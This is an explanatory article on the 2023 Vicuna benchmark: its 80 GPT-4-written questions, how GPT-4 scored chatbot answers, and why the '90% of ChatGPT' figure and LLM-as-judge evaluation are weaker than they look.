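# The Vicuna benchmark and GPT-4 as a judge of chatbots: the questions, the scoring method and its limits

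## Why chatbots came to be graded by another model

The Vicuna benchmark is a set of 80 questions for chatbots and a scoring method in which another AI model, GPT-4, grades the answers. LMSYS, a group of students and academics from UC Berkeley, Stanford and other universities, published it on 30 March 2023 alongside its own chatbot, Vicuna. OpenAI had released GPT-4 earlier that month. In *Vicuna* (2023), the blog post announcing the chatbot, LMSYS claimed that Vicuna had more than 90% of ChatGPT's quality, but qualified the claim with an asterisk and the words "fun and non-scientific evaluation". Grading by a language model has since become the dominant way of evaluating language models, according to Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) in *Reliability without Validity*.

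The reasons lie in how people built chatbots in early 2023, and in how poorly the existing tests suited them.

### From base model to chatbot

A chatbot begins as a base model, which developers train to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous amount of text. Vicuna's base model was Meta's LLaMA. *LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023) describes versions with 7 to 65 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, trained on 1 to 1.4 trillion tokens of publicly available text. A base model continues whatever text it receives. After a question, it may produce an answer, more questions, or the same sentence over and over, because all of these occur in its training text.

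Instruction tuning is a second, much shorter round of training, using examples of requests paired with good responses. It changes how the model responds to requests but not its architecture, and most of the model's knowledge comes from the first round. OpenAI had already shown the effect with InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3. The InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), describes a further step that uses human preferences between outputs as the reward signal, and reports that the tuned models followed explicit constraints more reliably.

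On 13 March 2023, a Stanford group released Alpaca, which made instruction tuning cheap (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023). The group started from 175 human-written instructions and answers, and prompted an OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, to write 52,000 more like them. The data cost under $500. Tuning the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on it took three hours on eight GPUs and cost under $100.

The Vicuna team kept most of this recipe but took its examples from ShareGPT, a website where people posted their conversations with ChatGPT. The team collected about 70,000 conversations, filtered out some inappropriate or low-quality ones and cut long ones into segments. During training it counted errors only on the chatbot's side of each conversation, so that the model learned to write ChatGPT's part and not the user's. Tuning the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA took a day on eight GPUs. It cost only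 about $300, partly because the team rented spare cloud machines that the provider could take back at any moment.

Alpaca was trained on single exchanges with an average response of 65 tokens. Vicuna was trained on ShareGPT conversations. In a larger ShareGPT collection that the Vicuna team used a few months later, the average conversation had 2.9 turns and the average response 373 tokens. Vicuna accordingly wrote longer and more structured answers than Alpaca, which matters for the scoring because a judge may reward length for its own sake.

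### Why the existing tests fell short

Exams, the obvious way to compare two language models in 2023, mostly measure what the base model already knew. The best known, MMLU, consists of multiple-choice questions from the humanities, sciences and social sciences, which a short program can mark. The Vicuna team supported this point with figures in its follow-up study, *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023). It tested the same models on MMLU and on MT-bench, the open-ended question set that it created to replace the Vicuna benchmark, and GPT-4 marked the MT-bench answers out of 10.

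| Model (13 billion parameters) | Training text | MMLU | MT-bench score from GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, the base model | 1 trillion tokens | 47.0 | 2.61 |
| Alpaca | LLaMA plus 4.4 million tokens | 48.1 | 4.53 |
| Vicuna, later version | LLaMA plus 370 million tokens | 52.1 | 6.39 |

Alpaca gained one point on MMLU and Vicuna gained five, but Vicuna's score on the open-ended questions more than doubled. The 7-billion-parameter LLaMA scored 35.2 on MMLU, twelve points below the larger LLaMA, but got a slightly higher mark from GPT-4 (2.74). The two tests measure different things. The table does not show whether GPT-4 measured the right thing, since the last column consists of GPT-4's own marks.

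In the same study, Zheng and colleagues asked LLaMA-13B and Vicuna-13B an MMLU question about what happens when the US Federal Reserve buys bonds. Both correctly answered that the money supply increases, so they would have scored equally on that question alone. They were then asked how this affects daily life, with three examples. LLaMA produced a list that repeated "increasing the money supply" in slight variations, while Vicuna wrote three short paragraphs on interest rates, inflation and employment.

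Marking the second question is the hard part, because it has no single right answer. Researchers in machine translation and summarisation had long dealt with free text by counting the words it shares with a reference answer that a person wrote. The standard metric for translation is BLEU:

BLEU = BP × exp(Σ wₙ log pₙ), with n running from 1 to 4

Here pₙ is the share of n-word runs in the answer that also occur in the reference, wₙ is the weight given to runs of n words, and BP is a penalty for answers shorter than the reference. ROUGE, BLEU's counterpart in summarisation, puts more emphasis on how much of the reference the answer covers.

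Suppose someone asks how to sleep better, and the reference answer is "Keep a regular bedtime and avoid caffeine after noon." The reply "Go to bed at the same hour each night and skip afternoon coffee" gives the same advice, but its BLEU score is zero because it shares only the word "and" with the reference, and no two-word sequence. The reply "Keep a regular bedtime and avoid caffeine before noon" gets the caffeine advice wrong but scores 0.75.

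Researchers on dialogue systems knew about this problem well before Vicuna. *A Review of Evaluation Techniques for Social Dialogue Systems* (2017) also attributes it to the many valid replies that share few or no word sequences with the reference. *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System* (2016) reports that BLEU's correlation with human ratings weakened once the researchers removed punctuation and function words, so some of its already weak correlation came from text that carries hardly any meaning. In *Achieving Reliable Human Assessment of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems* (2022), versions of BLEU and ROUGE had correlations with human ratings between −0.71 and −0.88, meaning that higher word overlap went with worse ratings.

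The case against word overlap is weaker now than it looked in 2023. *BLEUBERI* (2025) reports that when strong language models write the references, BLEU agrees with human preferences nearly as well as leading reward models (models trained to predict such preferences), and that agreement improves with several references per question. Poor references were therefore part of the problem. But this use of BLEU still needs a strong model to write the references, which is fairly close to asking that model to grade the answers.

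The remaining option was human raters. The Alpaca group had used its own five student authors, who compared Alpaca's answers with those of text-davinci-003 without knowing which was which. Alpaca won 90 comparisons and lost 89. LMSYS objected that the best chatbots now answered the questions in that test so well that people struggled to tell the answers apart.

Harder questions need more careful raters, who have to be paid. For their later study, Zheng and colleagues recruited mostly graduate students and paid them $20 for 20 questions, about $35 an hour. At a dollar a comparison, testing every pairing of six chatbots on 80 questions takes 1,200 comparisons and costs $1,200, for one opinion on each. A developer who retrains a chatbot every week has to pay for new comparisons each time. Human ratings also lack a firm standard. Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025), in *Neither Valid nor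 Reliable?*, cite a review of twenty years of human evaluation in the field, which found vague instructions to raters and criteria that researchers often left undefined.

GPT-4 seemed suited to grading chatbots because it could judge free text without a reference answer, worked in seconds, and gave an explanation with each verdict. Zheng and colleagues also suggested on theoretical grounds that such models' verdicts might well resemble human ones, because developers had often already trained the models on human preferences.

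### Three ways to ask for a verdict

A judge model is a language model used to score or compare other models' answers. Zheng and colleagues distinguish three ways of asking for these judgments, which can be combined.

In pairwise comparison, the judge model receives a question with two answers and names the better one or declares a tie. Human evaluators use the same procedure, as Stanford CRFM's *HELM Instruct* (2024) also describes it. Seeing the answers side by side helps the judge notice small differences. But one answer has to come first, which may sway the verdict, and the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of models, from 15 pairs for six chatbots to 190 for twenty.

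In single-answer grading, the judge scores one answer at a time, usually from 1 to 10. Twenty chatbots need only twenty rounds of grading, and an evaluator can add a new model without regrading the others. But two answers of slightly different quality may both get an 8. The scores are also likely to shift more than pairwise verdicts when the judge model changes, which is a practical worry because a company can replace the model behind its service.

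Reference-guided grading adds a worked solution to either of these methods. It suits mathematics and other questions with a checkable answer, but helps much less with a travel blog post, which can be written well in many ways. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 solve each problem before it saw the chatbots' answers. This saves people from writing the solutions, but whenever GPT-4 gets a problem wrong, it judges the answers against a wrong reference.

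The original Vicuna benchmark mixed the first two forms: GPT-4 saw two answers side by side and gave each a score out of 10.

### Win rate, agreement and kappa

Evaluators usually summarize pairwise verdicts as a win rate, the share of questions on which the judge prefers one model's answer to another's. Alpaca's 90 wins and 89 losses give a win rate of 50.3%. Evaluators can drop ties or count each as half a win, and the choice can change the result. The win rate also depends on the opponent. *alpaca eval*, the software page of a later benchmark, defines the win rate against one fixed reference model, whereas Zheng and colleagues average over all the other models in the study.

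Win rates measure chatbots, so researchers assess a judge separately, by comparing its verdicts with someone else's, most often a human's. Agreement is the share of cases in which two judges give the same verdict. When several people have voted on a question, Zheng and colleagues pick one of them at random. A judge model can therefore agree with humans more often than they agree with each other, by voting with the majority. If three people vote A, A and B, only one of the three possible pairs of people agrees (33%), but a model that votes A agrees with two of the three people (67%).

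Agreement also flatters a judge when one verdict is common. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two judges would agree if each kept its usual mix of verdicts but assigned them at random. In an invented set of 100 comparisons between a strong chatbot and a weak one, a human prefers the strong one 80 times, the judge model prefers it 90 times, and they agree on 82 cases. By chance, they would both pick the strong chatbot in 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% of cases and the weak one in 0.2 × 0.1 = 2%, for a total of 74%. Kappa is (0.82 − 0.74) / (1 − 0.74), or about 0.31. A program that always picked the strong chatbot, without reading the answers, would agree with the human 80% of the time but have a kappa of zero.

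Published agreement figures still need to be read with care. Norman and colleagues tested 21 judge models on MT-bench and found that agreement was 34 to 41 percentage points above kappa for all of them. The best by kappa, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, had 84.9% agreement and a kappa of 0.51. With three possible verdicts and chance agreement of about one third, 84.9% should give a kappa of roughly 0.77. Ties seem to explain the difference, because the agreement figure leaves out questions that humans called a tie, while the chance baseline behind kappa allows for them. The gap between agreement and kappa is therefore only partly a correction for chance, and some of it comes from counting different votes.

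### Does the verdict repeat, and does it mean anything?

Evidence about a judge model should address both its reliability and its validity. These terms come from measurement theory, the branch of social science that deals with turning abstract concepts into numbers. Reliability is whether the judge gives the same verdict twice. Chehbouni and colleagues tie it to random error, which makes the same procedure produce different results when repeated. Validity is whether the verdict tracks what the evaluator wants to know. Systematic error undermines validity, and repetition does not remove it. *LLJ Cards* (2026) considers a judge's scores valid when one can meaningfully read them as scores of the concept they are supposed to assess.

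A judge can give consistent verdicts without measuring what it is meant to measure. Qwen 3 8B, a small model from Alibaba, was the most repeatable judge in Norman and colleagues' study, at 0.992 on a scale where 1 is perfect. It saw every pair of answers in both orders, so it should have chosen each position half the time, but it was off by 19 percentage points. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) compare a judge that is consistent but not valid to a thermometer stuck at one reading. They asked seven judge models whether scientific claims went beyond their evidence, and then edited the claims. The judges kept their verdict after 94.5% of the edits that made no difference to the right answer, but changed it after only 31.9% of the edits that did, as human annotators had determined. Grading claims is a narrower task than grading chatbots, but a consistency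 check would not have revealed the problem.

The quality of a chatbot's answer is loosely defined. LMSYS asked GPT-4 to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and detail, but an answer can be strong on some of these and weak on others. In its answer about the Federal Reserve, for example, Vicuna wrote that interest rates on mortgages and car loans may go up when the Fed buys bonds, although bond purchases normally push rates down. GPT-4 preferred this answer to LLaMA's repetitive list, as most people would, but its explanation also described the answer as accurate.

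## The eighty questions and their categories

Graders can check more of the answer to some questions than to others. LMSYS released the 80 questions of the Vicuna benchmark in a file, question.jsonl, that lists each question's number, text and category. Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data, has a copy of the file, along with LLaMA's and Alpaca's answers and GPT-4's reviews of them.

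Accounts of the benchmark differ on the number of categories. The LMSYS blog post describes eight categories of ten questions, including "coding/math tasks". *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues, 2026) lists nine. The question file has nine labels because it separates coding (seven questions) from math (three), which the blog post counts as one category.

| Category | Questions | Example |
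|---|---|---|
| Generic | 10 | "How can I develop my critical thinking skills?" |
| Knowledge | 10 | "How can governments utilize fiscal and monetary policies to combat economic recessions?" |
| Roleplay | 10 | "How would you introduce yourself as a medieval knight at a royal banquet?" |
| Common sense | 10 | "Do we have a moral obligation to explore space …?" |
| Fermi | 10 | "How many lightning strikes occur on Earth each day?" |
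| Counterfactual | 10 | "What if the Suez Canal had never been constructed?" |
| Coding | 7 | "Implement a regular expression in Python to validate an email address." |
| Math | 3 | "Solve for x in the equation 3x + 10 = 5(x - 2)." |
| Writing | 10 | "Write a symphony concert review, discussing the orchestra's performance …" |

The true number of questions in each category matters because LMSYS added up the scores over all 80 questions. A chatbot that scored 1 instead of 10 on every math question would lose only 27 points out of 800. A separate average for math would be based on only three answers, too few to be reliable.

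### What a good answer needs

Only the math questions have a single exact answer. They ask for the value of a cubic expression (39), the solution of a linear equation (10) and the distance between two points (also 10). A good answer shows its steps, but a short program could check the result.

The coding questions are standard exercises from introductory courses, such as binary search or a queue built from two stacks. A good answer is a program that runs and handles unusual inputs, such as an empty list. A grader could run the program on inputs with known outputs, but the benchmark came without such tests, so GPT-4 only read the code. LMSYS noticed at the time that GPT-4 was not very good at judging code and math. Even for coding questions, the right answer can be a little vague. The official rules for email addresses allow forms that most short patterns reject, so someone has to decide which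 addresses a pattern should accept.

Fermi questions, named after the physicist Enrico Fermi, ask for a rough estimate of a quantity that is hard to measure, usually by multiplying several simpler guesses. All ten end with the same request to explain the reasoning step by step. A good answer states its assumptions, multiplies correctly and lands within perhaps a factor of ten of the truth. Some answers are much easier for a grader to check than others. A grader can calculate the number of atoms in a grain of salt fairly accurately, at about 10¹⁸ for a cube 0.3 millimetres wide, but the number of words people speak in a day is far less certain.

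The generic and knowledge categories are hard to tell apart. A question about quantum computing is classed as generic, for example, while one about natural selection is classed as knowledge. The only guidance in the documentation is that questions in a category should be similar or come from the same source. A good answer to a knowledge question needs correct facts and a clear explanation. A grader can check each statement, but there is no list of what the answer must contain. LLaMA's answer on recessions, for instance, put interest-rate changes under fiscal rather than monetary policy. GPT-4 pointed out the mistake but still gave the answer 8 out of 10, against 6 for Alpaca's shorter one. Most generic questions ask for advice or an overview, and even a grader who can spot bad advice has little basis for ranking two sensible lists of tips.

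The "common sense" questions are open-ended. The label is slightly misleading because tests of common sense in AI research usually have one answer that most people would give. One question asks why someone might prefer a paper map to a GPS device, and a good answer offers plausible reasons from everyday life. Two others ask for value judgments, one on space exploration and one on whether jobs matter more than technological progress. For these two, a grader can check whether the answer deals with both sides, but not whether its conclusion is correct.

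Roleplay questions ask the chatbot to speak in character, and a grader can check whether it does. When asked to tell its origin story as a superhero, LLaMA replied that it was really a chatbot from the University of Waterloo. Some roleplay answers also contain facts that a grader can check, such as LLaMA's claim, as a mountain climber, that it saw green trees and bushes from the summit of Everest. But graders have to rely on taste to judge whether a pirate captain's speech would rouse a crew.

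Half of the writing questions ask for letters and emails, and half ask for scripts, reviews and a travel blog post. A good answer has the right form and tone and is ready to use. The questions name no film, orchestra or product, so the chatbot has to invent the details, and the grader cannot check them unless they refer to something real. For example, LLaMA reviewed an imaginary film and then attributed it to Steven Spielberg and the novel *Ready Player One*, and GPT-4 marked the link to the novel as an inaccuracy.

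The counterfactual questions all begin with "What if". To answer one, a chatbot has to know what happened and argue what would have followed from a change. These questions have no right answer to look up.

A program could check the answers to the ten math and coding questions and parts of the answers to the ten Fermi questions. Scoring the other 60 depends on the grader's judgment.

### A Fermi question: blinks in a lifetime

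One question asks how many times the average human blinks in a lifetime. Suppose a person blinks 15 times a minute during 16 waking hours and lives for 79 years:

15 × 60 × 16 × 365 × 79 ≈ 415 million

At 10 blinks a minute the result is about 277 million, and at 20 it is about 554 million, so any well-argued figure in the hundreds of millions is reasonable.

LLaMA's estimate of lifetime blinks used 20,000 to 30,000 blinks a day and a life of 29,415 days. Multiplying these gives 588 million to 882 million, but its answer was 1.48 trillion to 2.94 trillion, which is about 2,500 to 3,300 times too large. A grader could catch this error with a calculator. The totals are also inconsistent with each other, because the higher daily rate is one and a half times the lower one, while the higher total is twice the lower one.

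Alpaca's answer was that a person blinks 14,400 times a day and roughly 50 million times in a lifetime. At that daily rate, a person would reach 50 million before the age of ten.

GPT-4 scored LLaMA's answer 7 and Alpaca's 8. It attributed LLaMA's overestimate to its daily rate and called Alpaca's answer more accurate, but did not mention that neither total followed from the chatbot's own daily rate. The ranking is defensible, since 50 million is much closer to the truth than a trillion, but the scores seem generous for two answers that got the multiplication wrong.

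A grader could also look up life expectancy and published blink rates, though blink rates vary with age and activity. The grader can't check the total, because nobody has counted a lifetime of blinks. The result can therefore be uncertain by a factor of about two without being wrong, but the arithmetic must be correct.

### A counterfactual question: no Black Death

Another question asks what would have happened if the Black Death had not occurred in the 14th century. Alpaca replied that Europe's population might have continued to grow "unabated", with faster urbanization and economic growth. A grader can check the background to this claim. The plague killed perhaps a third to a half of Europe's people, so a larger population seems likely, at least for a while. But a severe famine had struck northern Europe in 1315, and growth had already stalled in many regions before the plague, so unabated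 growth is doubtful.

Alpaca's answer also included the claim that the Renaissance and the scientific revolution would have come earlier. No evidence can settle this. A grader can only compare it with what historians have argued, for example that the shortage of workers after the plague raised wages, weakened serfdom and may have hastened economic change. An answer that ignores this argument is weaker but not necessarily false.

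Two other claims in Alpaca's answer are poorly reasoned. The first is that the industrial revolution might have been unnecessary, or later and smaller, but the answer doesn't explain why an earlier scientific revolution would have had that effect. The second is that diseases might have spread more slowly, allowing denser populations, although crowding usually helps diseases spread.

LLaMA's answer described the plague itself, covering the bacterium, a death toll of 75 million and today's better treatments. A grader could verify most of this, but it does not address the question. GPT-4 gave LLaMA 7 and Alpaca 9, and described both answers as accurate. Calling an answer about a world that never existed "accurate" can mean little more than that it fits what we know and does not contradict itself. Alpaca's answer had weak points in both respects, and GPT-4 did not mention them.

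Sometimes a question's premise needs correcting. One question supposes that Alan Turing had not cracked the Enigma code, but Polish mathematicians had broken an earlier version in 1932, and Turing was one of many people who worked on the later ones. A well-informed answer would say so, but neither LLaMA's nor Alpaca's did. GPT-4 gave Alpaca a score of 9 for a confident paragraph on how the war would have lasted longer.

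### How GPT-4 and the team produced the questions

LMSYS chose the categories, then prompted GPT-4 to write "diverse, challenging questions that baseline models struggle with" and selected ten per category. This took little time and money, and produced fresh questions on a wide range of subjects. But the blog post does not include the prompt, the rejected questions or the selection criteria. It also does not name the baseline models or indicate whether the team tried the questions on them before choosing.

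Choosing questions for their difficulty can distort a comparison. Suppose two chatbots each fail on a random 30% of requests, and a team keeps only the requests the first one fails. The first chatbot then scores 0% and the second about 70%, although they are equally good. LMSYS's selection was surely much milder, and Vicuna's lead over LLaMA is too large to come only from that selection. But the lead may be larger or smaller on ordinary requests.

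The question file has no answer key, so GPT-4 graded the answers to its own questions from memory. One question asks how many times the Earth has orbited the Sun since life began. The Earth is about 4.5 billion years old, so the answer must be lower than that. LLaMA answered 4.7 billion. GPT-4 called this correct and criticized Alpaca for assuming that life was only 4.5 billion years old.

GPT-4's questions are also tidier than what people tend to type into a chatbot. They are grammatical and self-contained, whereas real users paste in part of an email or leave out details the chatbot needs. Some of GPT-4's questions may also have resembled Vicuna's training data. LMSYS listed the leakage of test questions into training data among the problems of existing benchmarks, but it did not report searching the ShareGPT conversations for similar questions.

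### What the questions leave out

Every question stands alone, so the benchmark does not test whether a chatbot can handle a follow-up, accept a correction or remember what the user said earlier. This gap is odd because LMSYS had adapted Vicuna's training to multi-turn conversations.

All 80 questions are in English, and the longest has about 30 words. None comes with a text to read, so the benchmark doesn't test summarizing a report, translating a passage or answering questions about a long document. It also doesn't test extraction, which means pulling particular facts out of a text and became a category in MT-bench.

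No question asks for anything dangerous, so a chatbot that helped with every harmful request would lose no points for doing so. GPT-4's grading criteria did not cover harm either, although LMSYS acknowledged that it had not done enough to make Vicuna safe. In 2024, Stanford CRFM reused the questions as one of seven sets of instructions in HELM Instruct and scored harmlessness separately.

The questions also contain few precise constraints. None sets a word limit, for instance, so a chatbot can add any amount of detail without breaking an instruction. This favours long answers, because detail was one of GPT-4's four criteria.

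### How hard the questions were, and whether they still separate models

GPT-4's published reviews of LLaMA and Alpaca give some idea of how challenging the questions were in March 2023. In this comparison GPT-4 saw LLaMA's answer first every time. The averages by category, out of 10, are as follows:

| Category | LLaMA-13B | Alpaca-13B |
|---|---|---|
| Generic | 7.6 | 8.1 |
| Knowledge | 7.5 | 8.2 |
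| Roleplay | 6.6 | 8.0 |
| Common sense | 7.5 | 8.5 |
| Fermi | 5.9 | 5.9 |
| Counterfactual | 7.1 | 8.7 |
| Coding | 4.1 | 5.9 |
| Math | 4.3 | 1.0 |
| Writing | 6.1 | 8.8 |
| All 80 questions | 6.6 | 7.6 |

Alpaca averaged at least 8 out of 10 in six categories, so a better chatbot could beat its average there by at most two points. The 60 questions in these categories are the ones with no checkable answer. Only the Fermi, coding and math categories left room for a much higher score.

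GPT-4 was also lenient, so high scores do not prove that the questions were easy. When asked about a world in which Columbus had not discovered the Americas, LLaMA wrote a short biography of Columbus and got a 7. When asked what would have happened if van Gogh had been successful, it explained why he had been unsuccessful and got another 7.

Scores varied widely among much weaker models. Wijeratne and Marikar (2023), in *Better Question-Answering Models on a Budget*, tuned small versions of OPT, an older model family from Meta, and had GPT-4 score their answers with a stricter prompt. The totals ranged from 125 to 439 out of 800. The best model got 86 out of 100 on common sense, but 26 on Fermi questions and 7 out of 70 on coding. A base model with 2.7 billion parameters got the lowest total, while a base model half its size got 287. Wijeratne and Marikar could not explain this, but they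 noticed that the larger model gave curt answers and tended to insult the user.

The questions were too easy for the strongest chatbots almost from the start. ChatGPT already averaged 8.7 in LMSYS's original comparison with Vicuna. By the summer, in a note on the archived code, LMSYS (2023) called the questions "relatively easy" and advised people to use its newer set. HELM Instruct, which used a broader collection that included these questions, found that many models scored close to perfect for understandability but had more room to improve on helpfulness and conciseness. Scoring each criterion separately can therefore reveal some differences that a single overall score hides.

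The questions no longer usefully separate strong chatbots. Current models routinely solve the math and coding exercises. The questions and many answers to them have been public since 2023, so they have probably entered training data. Nearly all strong models answer the open questions competently, and their answers differ mainly in length, tone and layout. The set is still useful for research on judge models. Xu and colleagues used 320 answers, four to each question, to test whether six judge models favoured a score because of its place in the list of options. On these answers, four of the six showed a statistically significant preference for certain positions.

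## How GPT-4 scored the answers and what "90% of ChatGPT" means

The 90% figure is one sum of GPT-4's scores divided by another. LMSYS released the scripts and prompts, so anyone can follow the calculation from the chatbots' answers to the final percentage.

### Five chatbots, two answers at a time

Five chatbots answered the 80 questions: the 13-billion-parameter versions of LLaMA, Alpaca and Vicuna, plus ChatGPT and Google's Bard. LMSYS ran the first three itself, with a limit of 1,024 tokens per answer and a temperature of 0.7. Temperature controls how random the choice of each token is, and at this setting a second run would have produced somewhat different answers. A script fetched ChatGPT's answers from OpenAI. Bard had no public API, and the instructions in the Hugging Face copy of the files suggest entering its answers by hand.

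Another script then put each question, a baseline's answer and Vicuna's answer into a single prompt for GPT-4. The baselines were the four other chatbots, so the 80 questions took 320 prompts. The prompts labeled the chatbots "Assistant 1" and "Assistant 2" instead of naming them.

Vicuna seems to have been Assistant 2 every time. The names of the four review files put the baseline first and Vicuna second, and the results page, copied in Hugging Face's *Vicuna Evaluation Examples*, labels the second assistant "Vicuna, our model". A fixed order is a weakness because a judge may favour one position, although the prompt included an instruction not to let the order affect the judgment.

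### Three prompts for three kinds of question

The blog post describes a single set of criteria, but the prompt file, prompt.jsonl, contains separate prompts for coding and math.

| Prompt | Questions | What GPT-4 had to assess | When it gave the scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 70 | Helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, level of detail | First |
| Coding | 7 | Correctness, efficiency, comments, coding standards | First |
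| Math | 3 | The result and each step, after solving the problem itself | Last |

All three prompts called for scores from 1 to 10. The general prompt stated that higher was better, but not how to weigh the four criteria or what a 5 or an 8 meant. The coding prompt defined the ends of the scale, with 1 for "no code/no sense" and 10 for "perfect".

Vicuna probably stood to gain the most from being scored on detail. Its answer file is the largest of the five that Hugging Face lists, at 132 kilobytes, compared with 108 for ChatGPT's and 57 for Alpaca's.

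GPT-4 reviewed each pair of answers once, at a temperature of 0.2. This low setting makes the output fairly repeatable, but a comment in the code shows that the team had not yet worked out the best temperature. The script looked for two numbers on the first line of the review. If it could not find them, it recorded −1 for both chatbots and flagged the scores for manual correction. This must have happened with the math questions, where GPT-4 began with its own solution. Each chatbot's total was the sum of its scores, with every question counting equally.

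### Why the explanation could not inform the score

A language model writes one token at a time, and each new token depends only on the text that is already there. For 77 of the 80 questions, GPT-4 had to write both scores before its explanation. The scores could therefore influence the explanation, but GPT-4 could not change them if the explanation revealed a mistake. The scores were still not arbitrary, because GPT-4 had processed both answers before it wrote anything.

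GPT-4's reviews of LLaMA and Alpaca, which used the same three prompts, include scores that clearly contradict the prompt's definition. Under that definition, an answer to a coding question should score 1 if it contains no code. On a question that asks for a queue built from two stacks, GPT-4 gave Alpaca's answer a 7, then noted that it contained no code and wrote a working program itself. On the binary search question, GPT-4 gave Alpaca a 7 for a description without code, then explained that the task required code.

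In the math reviews, by contrast, GPT-4 solved the problem before scoring the answers. It worked out that a cubic expression equaled 39, then gave both chatbots a score of 1 because LLaMA had answered 26 and Alpaca had answered 1. The Fermi questions also require arithmetic, but they came under the general prompt, so GPT-4 scored the estimates of lifetime blinks before doing any multiplication. This may be one reason it missed that neither chatbot's total followed from the daily rate it had given.

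The order matters less for many judge models of 2025 and 2026, which reason at length before their visible reply. They can check the answers during that reasoning, even if the reply starts with a score.

### The totals and the two meanings of 90%

LMSYS published the following totals, out of a maximum of 800. The last two columns follow from them.

| Baseline | Baseline's total | Vicuna's total | Average per question (baseline, Vicuna) | Vicuna's total relative to the baseline's |
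|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-13B | 513 | 694 | 6.4, 8.7 | 135% |
| Alpaca-13B | 583 | 704 | 7.3, 8.8 | 121% |
| Bard | 664 | 655.5 | 8.3, 8.2 | 99% |
| ChatGPT | 693 | 638 | 8.7, 8.0 | 92% |

The headline figure comes from the last row:

relative score = Vicuna's total / ChatGPT's total = 638 / 693 ≈ 0.92

LMSYS rounded this down to "more than 90%". The difference of 55 points amounts to about 0.7 points per question.

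The blog post's opening paragraph uses "more than 90%" twice, with different meanings. Vicuna had more than 90% of the quality of ChatGPT and Bard, which is a ratio of scores. It also outperformed LLaMA and Alpaca in more than 90% of cases, which is a share of questions.

LMSYS also reported that GPT-4 rated Vicuna's answer as better than or equal to ChatGPT's on 45% of the questions (36 of 80), a much less flattering result than the 90%. ChatGPT won the other 44. The post does not separate Vicuna's wins from its ties. If a tie counts as half a win, Vicuna's win rate was somewhere between 22.5% (if all 36 were ties) and 45% (if all were wins), so the 45% does not show that the two chatbots were nearly even.

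The 92% and the 45% can both be true because GPT-4's scores were close together. Suppose one chatbot gets an 8 on every question and its rival gets a 9. The first chatbot loses all 80 comparisons, but by LMSYS's formula it has 89% (640 / 720) of its rival's quality.

The same formula gives LLaMA a surprisingly high 74% of Vicuna's "quality" (a total score of 513 against 694), although GPT-4 preferred Vicuna's answer on more than 90% of the questions. Alpaca also lost to Vicuna on more than 90% of the questions, but its score was 83%.

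### Why a ratio of scores is not a ratio of quality

Dividing one measurement by another makes sense only if zero on the scale means none of what is being measured. A 10-kilogram bag is twice as heavy as a 5-kilogram one, but a day at 20 °C is not twice as warm as one at 10 °C, because zero degrees Celsius does not mean an absence of heat. In Fahrenheit, the same two days are at 68 and 50 degrees, a ratio of 1.36.

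An answer with twice the score from GPT-4 isn't necessarily twice as good, just as 20°C isn't twice as hot as 10°C. The scale starts at 1, so a chatbot with the worst possible score on every question would still be rated at 10% of the quality of a perfect one. In practice, GPT-4 often gave useless answers much more than 1. LLaMA got a 4 for a travel post about Hawaii that consisted of one line announcing that a sample post would follow. It got another 4 when it was asked to draft an apology to a customer and only asked for the customer's name. When LLaMA left an answer blank, GPT-4 gave it a 0, which is below the scale's minimum.

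The relative score changes a good deal with the choice of zero. The next table subtracts a different starting point from every score before dividing:

| Score treated as "no quality" | Vicuna relative to ChatGPT | LLaMA relative to Vicuna |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (LMSYS's formula) | 92% | 74% |
| 1 | 91% | 71% |
| 4 | 85% | 52% |
| 6 | 74% | 15% |

With 4 as the starting point, for example, Vicuna's figure is (638 − 320) / (693 − 320), or 85%. Nothing in the prompts shows which row is right. ChatGPT stays ahead of Vicuna in every row, and Vicuna ahead of LLaMA, so the choice affects the percentage but not the order of the chatbots.

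The steps of the scale may also be unequal. Adding up scores treats going from 3 to 4 as the same improvement as going from 8 to 9, but the first might turn a useless answer into a poor one, while the second might add an extra example. The share of questions won avoids this problem because it uses only the order of the two scores, but it counts a narrow win as much as a large one.

Even a sound ratio would not show how good either chatbot was. Stanford CRFM raised this objection to two later evaluations that compare models, AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between two anonymous chatbots' answers. A high rating on either does not show whether a model makes things up 1% or 50% of the time. Likewise, 92% of ChatGPT's score does not mean that Vicuna could do 92% of the tasks ChatGPT could do, or that 92% of its statements were true.

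The percentage also depends on the questions. By June 2023, LMSYS had switched to the harder MT-bench, on which GPT-4 graded each answer separately. LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Updates (Week 8)* gives Vicuna-13B 6.39 out of 10 and GPT-3.5-turbo, the model behind ChatGPT, 7.94. By the March formula, that is 80%, compared with the roughly 90% reported in March. The two results are not strictly comparable, because LMSYS had also changed the grading method and was using a later version of Vicuna, but the drop is unlikely to mean that Vicuna had become that much worse in three months.

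### The same answers, four different totals

GPT-4 gave Vicuna a total of 638 points when scoring it against ChatGPT and 704 when scoring it against Alpaca. This 66-point difference is larger than the 55 points by which Vicuna trailed ChatGPT.

GPT-4 almost certainly scored the same 80 Vicuna answers in all four comparisons, because the script that prepared the results page loads a single file of Vicuna's answers and matches it with all four sets of reviews. GPT-4 gave those answers 0.8 points more per question when the other answer came from Alpaca than when it came from ChatGPT. Vicuna's output varied from run to run, but that almost certainly doesn't explain the difference.

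Some of this could be chance, because GPT-4's scores vary slightly when it repeats a review. But small random differences would largely cancel out over 80 questions, and the pattern is what one would expect if GPT-4 was comparing the answers. A list of five tips, for example, may look more thorough beside a single sentence than beside a full page. Vicuna got its two highest totals next to the two weakest chatbots and its lowest next to the strongest. The pattern isn't perfect, because Vicuna scored 10 points lower next to LLaMA than next to Alpaca, the stronger of the two, but that difference is only about an eighth of a point per question.

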